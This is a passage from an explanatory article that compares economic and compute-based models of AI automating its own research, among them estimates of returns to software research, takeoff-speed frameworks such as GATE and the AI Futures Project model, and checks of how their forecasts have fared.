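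OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start. The report is good evidence that S, and therefore x, is rising, but it doesn't establish the present level, which could be 1% or 50%. Inference compute also counts as research effort, so if it grows this fast and takes a significant share of spending, total effort grows much faster than 3× a year. In that case, r is below 1 unless A has sped up to match.

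### After full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts later, when AI can replace every researcher at a company. They assume that 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each researcher while computing hardware stays fixed. They use surveys of researchers and simple calculations to estimate that software progress would immediately speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume software had been doubling every three months, so at the median speed-up it would then double every 11 days.

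What happens next depends on r. Davidson and Houlden begin with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in steps:

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
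| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final median estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 includes the upward adjustments but not all of the downward ones. The doubling for capability matters most. It reflects how many extra copies of an AI researcher a more capable one is worth. Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, the final estimate is about 0.6, and progress slows down from the start.

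They also let r fall as software approaches its physical limits, which they guess are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They base this guess on a comparison with the human brain, which learns with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation they expect the first fully automated researchers to need in training. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would accelerate for about the first two orders of magnitude and then slow.

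Even when r is above 1, acceleration can be gentle. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional test only compares the past growth of algorithm quality with that of research inputs. It doesn't show how quickly a loop that passes would speed up. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how well extra AI researchers work in parallel. Their median for p is 0.3, which means that twice the labour speeds up progress by only 23%. With r at 1.2, each doubling is then just 3% shorter than the last, compared with 11% if p were 1.

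Their simulations give a 57% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, within some one-year period, and an 18% chance that it makes at least ten. They advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously. A slowing loop could still bring rapid change for a while, because it would start fast. In an example from Eth and Davidson where r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling takes a month.

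### Cheaper AI labour and AI labour that can do more

The models so far treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of less capable ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

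Neither kind of progress is enough without the other. If AI becomes much more efficient but can do few new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61. At that value, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort by a factor of at most 5.9 if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 if it can do 90%. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

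Acceleration therefore requires two returns to each exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Tadepalli combines four studies to estimate that AI needs about 2.5 times less compute each year to do the same work (0.92 in natural logs), and uses 0.86 for the growth of research staff. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

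For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that previously only people could do. In logs,

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

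The figure 1.31 describes how task lengths vary, and 1.93 is the annual growth of the horizon. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two returns, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

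The efficiency return is so close to 1 that the choice of denominator determines whether it is above or below 1. It falls to 0.84 if effort triples each year (1.10 in logs), as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

The capability return looks safer, but it depends on test tasks being similar to real research, and some figures from Anthropic raise doubts about that. In 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's model research and development into 378 types of task, weighted by staff time. They reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% six months earlier, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share Claude does not lead fell from about 99% to 74%. At the rate Tadepalli infers from time horizons, it would have fallen to about 28%. Putting Anthropic's rate into his formula gives a return of about 0.8. That is probably too low, because leading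 a task is a stricter standard than being able to do it and companies take time to adopt new tools, but the gap suggests that his estimate of 3.5 is too high.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. It also never reaches full automation, and the model treats an AI system with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient.

### Hardware research and investment

All of these models hold hardware fixed, which rules out two further loops. AI can help to design better chips, and the income from AI can pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add both. An earlier version, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, gives a condition that is easy to calculate:

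0.5 × f_general + f_production + f_software + 5 × f_hardware > 1.

Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: general research, the production of goods and services, software research or hardware research. The numbers in front reflect returns to research in each field. Hardware has by far the highest, at 5, based on Moore's law. The slides use a rounded value of 1 for software, based on estimates of 0.83 from Stockfish and about 1.3 from other programs. Production is included because higher output pays for more machines and chips.

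Full automation of software research alone gives exactly 1, the threshold. Adding 5% automation everywhere else gives 0.025 + 0.05 + 1 + 0.25, or 1.33. With Stockfish's lower figure, the total is still 1.15. In the 2026 version's simulation, full automation in software and 5% elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Automating 20% of hardware research alone would also reach the threshold.

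These results depend on the high return for hardware, and Eth and Davidson warn that estimates of this kind may be too high. Chips have also improved because factories gained experience and grew larger, but the calculation counts those gains as results of research. The condition also doesn't show how long the loop takes. To simplify the mathematics, the slides assume that all equipment wears out in each period, while real chip factories and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

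| Model | Condition for acceleration | Number that decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | r × x × m > 1 | Extra effort per ECI point: about 9% | Not met on average since early 2025 |
| Eth and Davidson | r > 1 after full automation | r: about 1 to 4 | Probably met |
| Davidson and Houlden | r > 1, with r falling over time | r: 0.4 to 3.6 | About 60% likely to be met at first |
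| Tadepalli | Both returns > 1 | Efficiency return: 1.07 | Met in 49% of simulations |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Weighted sum over sectors > 1 | Return to hardware research: 5 | Met with full software automation and 5% elsewhere |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the models' different starting points. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI adds enough research effort, while Eth, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli's condition describes where present trends eventually lead, so it can hold even if progress isn't accelerating yet. The models differ more directly on r. On current evidence, an r of 3 would satisfy the first three conditions in the table, and an r of 0.7 would satisfy none of them.

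### Narrow gains and parts that run out

AI could get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else, which a model with a single number for capability cannot represent. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from a broad one, which produces economic value. Only the narrow capability has to respond strongly to A for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI learns fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and tuning a training run.

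In that case, A could rise faster and faster while most users saw little change. Broad capability might depend on data that better algorithms can't replace, or on judgement that is hard to test. But narrow and broad progress might not stay separate. A narrow system searching for better benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

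A narrow loop can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. In units where A starts at 1,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

with A₁ and A₂ both starting at 2. Making the second step ten times as efficient raises A to 1.8, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises A to 1.98. However good the second step becomes, A never gets past 2. Early gains in such a process would look like the start of an acceleration, and a modeller who measured x during that period would overestimate its later value.

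Some parts also have limited room for improvement. Chip utilisation, for example, can at most double from 50%. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to apple-picking, in which AI systems can reach apples only up to a certain height. The systems quickly pick the apples within reach, and progress then depends on how fast their reach improves.

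## Assembling a complete model and checking its forecasts

A forecast needs all of these parts in one set of equations. The modeller chooses an output, sets paths for hardware and spending, picks a research equation and starting values, and calculates the result year by year. The modeller can then vary the inputs to see which ones matter most, and compare the results with past data to judge how far to trust them.

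Three published models go through all of these steps. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI wrote the code for his model and later released its own, *GATE* (2025), which adds a simulated economy that determines how much is invested in AI. The most recent of the three is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

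### Choosing an output

Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so each model converts it into something more concrete. Davidson used the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year. His best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that automating 20% would take 10,000 times fewer. He considered ratios from ten to 100 million plausible.

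*GATE* also uses the share of tasks that AI can do, which rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute between two thresholds. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, and this share starts to rise at a lower threshold of 10³² operations and reaches 100% at an upper threshold of 10³⁶. A model trained with 10³⁴ effective operations is halfway between the thresholds on a logarithmic scale, so it can do 10% + 0.5 × 90%, or 55%, of tasks. If the lower threshold is 10²⁸ instead, the same model can do about 78%.

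Earlier forecasters mostly based such thresholds on the human brain. The AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence now, so its model extrapolates METR's time horizon to the point where AI becomes an "automated coder", which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Forecasters can compare the predicted horizon with that of each new AI model, but they still have to guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, was unsure whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

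### Setting paths for hardware and spending

In Davidson's model, training compute grows because chips get cheaper and developers spend more on the largest run. For a while, developers can also give one run a growing share of the world's chips. In a simplified version without any help from AI, effective compute grows about 5× a year at first, then slows to 2.5× a year as that share stops rising. Full automation takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, so at an average growth of half an order of magnitude a year, getting from one to the other takes eight years.

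*GATE* has one research equation for hardware price-performance and another for algorithms. Progress in both slows near physical limits, so halfway to the limit on a log scale, the same research effort produces half the growth it otherwise would. Better algorithms make every chip in use more effective, but companies have to buy new chips to benefit from a better chip design. The existing stock loses about 30% of its capacity each year as chips fail or become obsolete.

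Buying chips quickly also makes them more expensive. *GATE* multiplies their ordinary cost by

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x),

where x is the year's purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, and a and χ (chi) describe how hard it is to expand supply. With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, a year's purchases equal to the existing stock cost 2.3 times the ordinary price. Purchases of twice the stock cost 4.3 times the ordinary price. One reason for the rising cost is that a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

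In its model, the AI Futures Project sets the leading company's compute and staff in advance, with growth in both slowing over time. It assigns fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and AI programmers.

Better algorithms may raise spending on compute. If algorithmic efficiency, A, triples, each dollar buys three times as much effective compute. A company whose demand has a price elasticity of 1.5 (in absolute terms) then wants 5.2 times as much effective compute (3^1.5), which requires 1.7 times as many chips. If the elasticity is 0.5, it wants only 1.7 times as much and needs 42% fewer chips.

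Davidson assumed that investment would speed up once AI could do about 6% of cognitive tasks. In *GATE*, automation raises economic output, which provides more money for AI and a stronger reason to invest it. Its investor is an imaginary planner with perfect foresight who counts every benefit to society. Real companies would probably invest less, so users can add uncertainty or reduce the value the planner puts on research.

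Better algorithms were part of the reason companies spent more on training compute, so extrapolating past compute growth already includes some of this spending response. A modeller who adds a separate spending response to the trend would count that part twice.

### Choosing the research equation

All three models use a version of Jones's research equation, but they measure research effort differently. *GATE* uses total research spending, which combines people, experiments and AI labour. This measure is simple and still works if AI takes over the research, but it can't show what happens when money is plentiful and experienced researchers are scarce. Users can only approximate that shortage by lowering λ, the exponent on effort.

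Davidson divided research into many tasks. AI takes over the easier ones first, and people move to those that remain. As in Tadepalli's model, the remaining tasks limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole. Davidson also assumed that AI could automate research on software and hardware somewhat sooner than other cognitive work.

In the AI Futures Project's model, research effort is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiments need both programming and compute, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.87. The best human researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI systems' taste improves as effective compute grows. Once AI can do all the programming, experiment compute becomes the bottleneck, and most further acceleration has to come from better taste.

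| | Davidson | *GATE* | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives hardware | Chip research and spending on the largest run | Chip research and investment, with extra costs for fast growth | A path set in advance |
| What drives algorithms | Research by people and AI | Research spending | Experiments × research taste |
| Where people enter | In tasks AI can't yet do | Within research spending | As programmers and researchers, until AI replaces them |
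| Most influential inputs | Compute needed for full automation, and the gap between 20% and 100% | The two automation thresholds | Shape of the time-horizon trend, then the growth of AI research taste |

### Setting starting values and running the model

Starting values are often harder to find than growth rates. In 2023, Davidson inferred from AI market valuations of $10–100 billion that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. *GATE* chooses the starting share so that simulated spending on compute, as a share of the world economy, matches the actual figure. The AI Futures Project needs to know how much AI already speeds up research, but its only evidence is staff surveys and a METR trial in which developers overestimated the benefit.

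As a simple example of a model run, suppose training compute has been growing 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective compute has been growing 13.5×. Growth in compute then halves on a log scale, to about 2.1× a year (the square root of 4.5). If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute grows about 6.4× a year. If its growth also halves on a log scale, to about 1.7×, effective compute grows about 3.7×.

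The research equation gives a path between these two cases, because algorithms slow down gradually. Suppose experiment compute is the only research input and grows in step with training compute. Returns to research, r, are then ln 3 / ln 4.5, or 0.73. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1, algorithmic efficiency after t years is

A = 2 × 3^(t/2) − 1.

It reaches 2.5 after one year and 30 after five. It would have reached 243 after five years if it had kept tripling every year, and 16 if its growth had halved immediately.

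| Case | Gain in effective compute after five years | Years to a 10,000× gain |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 450,000× | 3.5 |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep tripling | 10,400× | 5.0 |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow gradually (β = 1) | 1,300× | 6.6 |
| Compute and algorithms both slow at once | 670× | 7.1 |

The last column uses Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20% and full automation. A slowdown in compute alone delays full automation by a year and a half, while one that immediately affects algorithms too delays it by more than three and a half years. The value of β matters less here. With r held at 0.73, the five-year gain is about 2,000× if β is 0.5 and 950× if β is 2.

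### A published forecast of a compute slowdown

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made a fuller forecast in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that experiment compute is the only input to research. They also assumed that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, and that algorithmic progress adjusts to a slowdown within months.

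From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate. Under the other assumptions, both trends can be steady only if the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a constant power. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if log compute grows half as fast, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

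Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. Those projections imply that compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. On that path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

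A slowdown delays more demanding milestones for longer because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the horizon's growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone previously due in 2030 moves to 2032, while one due in 2034 moves to 2040.

To test the constant power, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizon within each group of results, and 95% after they corrected for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. But the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two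 years to seven.

They also tried adding staff to the research equation. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduced the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gave staff a weight of 67%, although Ho and Whitfill had given this weight to compute. Swapping the weights brings the reduction to about 47%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Adding AI systems that do research could change the forecast much more. Whitfill and colleagues made compute the only research input, deliberately ruling out acceleration driven by software alone, and they say their forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins. The steady seven-month trend is also in doubt, because the horizon has doubled faster since 2023. Kokotajlo suspects companies caused the speed-up by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once it takes up most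 of their training compute. If he is right, the older trend may still be the better guide to the long run.

### Varying the inputs

Davidson showed how much each addition to his model changed the time from 20% to full automation.

| Version | Years |
|---|---|
| Simplified model, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 |
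| Median of simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The full model's extra bottlenecks add four years, and AI automation then removes seven. The simulations have a lower median partly because they exclude combinations in which full automation is easy but the gap is huge, and because they allow research to be much easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

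The compute needed for full automation strongly affects the date and speed of the transition. If the requirement is low, the compute gap between 20% and full automation must also be smaller. Developers then reach 20% automation while their largest run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of the gap by increasing that share. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes 10,000 simulations with Davidson's range of requirements and another set with lower ones. The median date for full automation is 2043 in Davidson's report, but about 2034 with the lower requirements, which have a median of around 10³¹ operations.

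The corresponding inputs in *GATE* are its two automation thresholds. Raising both 100-fold would delay automation until effective compute had grown another 100-fold. That would take about 1.8 years at 13.5× a year, though later automation would also reduce output and investment in the meantime.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the forecast date of an automated coder depends heavily on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. With Kokotajlo's settings, they do, and the forecast is 2029. If each doubling takes as much effective compute as the last, the forecast is 2034, and using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brings that back to 2030. Fitting a slightly different curve to the same data can therefore move the forecast by several years.

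After that milestone, the speed at which AI research taste improves matters most. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, taste alone doesn't accelerate progress, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Comparing a model with the record

A modeller can test the simple product of algorithms and compute against the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues' slope is 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of effective compute. If compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, the predicted gain is

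6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10) ≈ 17 points a year.

Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. With data to September 2026, it found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

The agreement is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for the model. The slope may already include the effect of better algorithms, because newer models generally have more compute as well. If it includes all of that effect, the correct prediction is 6.5 × 1.50, or about 10 points a year. Recent growth in compute is also unknown for most leading models, so the 4.5× is largely an extrapolation.

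Very different assumptions fit the observed rate equally well. If compute grows 4.5× a year, a slope of 6.5 with algorithms improving 2.1× a year gives 14.5 points a year, and so does a slope of 4 with algorithms improving 8.3× a year. But the two models would make very different predictions if compute stopped growing.

A straight line is a useful baseline for any such test. Ho and colleagues fitted one to the best models' scores on their original capability scale and found growth of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Their line leaves out compute, algorithms and researchers, and they warn that it would miss a slowdown in any of these. A complete model should predict capability at least as well as the line does, and it is most useful when the inputs stop following their old trends.

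### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, have predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s since around 2000. These predictions look better now than they did at the time, but the dates haven't arrived. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but he later moved his forecast to 2040.

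The inputs to newer models can be checked before their forecast dates arrive. Davidson wrote in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly once a year, while several later estimates are closer to 3× a year. According to the AI Futures Project, both compute and algorithms have improved faster than his model assumed. With his preferred settings, the model originally predicted full automation of cognitive work around 2040, but with updated data its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings. None of these dates has arrived, but the corrected inputs show that Davidson's original model was too slow.

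The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved the other way. Its April 2025 model, used for *AI 2027*, predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 with median settings. This is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, because the AI must also be much faster and more numerous than the best human programmers. The December 2025 model predicts it in December 2031. The project divided the five-year difference as follows:

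| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less research speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates for the time horizon and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as a research input | 1 year |

Most of this came from changes to the model rather than from new data. The earlier version had no diminishing returns to software research, as if β were 0. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before reaching the milestone. Lifland had suspected the old model might contain mistakes, and his own median was 2030, later than the model's forecast.

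Forecasts will be harder to check against the time horizon in future. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have largely given up measuring it by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to create and test on people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An exponential trend and a faster one can look much the same up to 16 hours, and choosing one over the other shifts Kokotajlo's forecast by five years.

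### Criticisms and replies

A common objection is that these models assume that enough compute would produce AI, and leave out data. Davidson accepted this limit, saying that his framework covers only the improvement and scaling of current methods. *GATE* argues that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better algorithms. That is a reason to start with compute, but it doesn't show that data will remain plentiful. Lifland moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of possible data shortages.

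Using a single number for algorithmic progress is also open to criticism, since some gains depend on the amount of compute. *GATE* lists this among its limitations. It uses one number to keep the calculations manageable, which is a fair defence for a first estimate but a weaker one for a forecast in which compute growth slows sharply.

Critics of the AI Futures Project can point out that recent time horizon data fit an exponential trend, without assuming that each doubling is easier than the last. Kokotajlo replies that if AI eventually beats people at programming tasks of any length, the horizon must become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. This is a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that a smooth curve is the right way to represent it. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds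 up programming, but nobody has run good studies of that at regular intervals.

The project's model also leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland adjusted for this outside the model. The simulations gave a 43% chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at almost every cognitive task) would follow an automated coder within three years, and he raised it to 60%, mainly because of these omissions. Such corrections can improve a forecast, but the final number no longer follows from the equations alone.

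Assumptions that users don't normally vary can create relationships in a model's results that don't reflect facts about AI. In Davidson's code, the compute needed to automate the easiest tasks depends on the size of the gap between 20% and full automation. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than he thought, while the requirement for 20% stays the same. The code then reduces the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of about 12, and the surge in investment comes about two and a half years earlier. A modeller can fix this by setting the lower requirements as fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%.

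The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are guesses. It argues that a forecaster who relies on intuition makes the same guesses without writing them down, while anyone who disagrees with a number in the model can change it and see how the forecast changes. However, changing one input at a time gives misleading results if the evidence for that change also affects another input.

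### Questions for judging a model

- What will people be able to observe, and how soon, that would show the forecast is wrong?
- Which inputs come from measurements, and which are guesses?
- What happens to algorithmic progress in the model if compute stops growing, or if companies stop hiring?
- Does it count anything twice, such as better use of chips, better data or the effect of algorithms on spending?
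- Which input moves the result most, and how wide is the plausible range for it?
- Does the model predict data it wasn't fitted to better than a straight line does?
- How far have its forecasts moved because of corrections to the model rather than new evidence?
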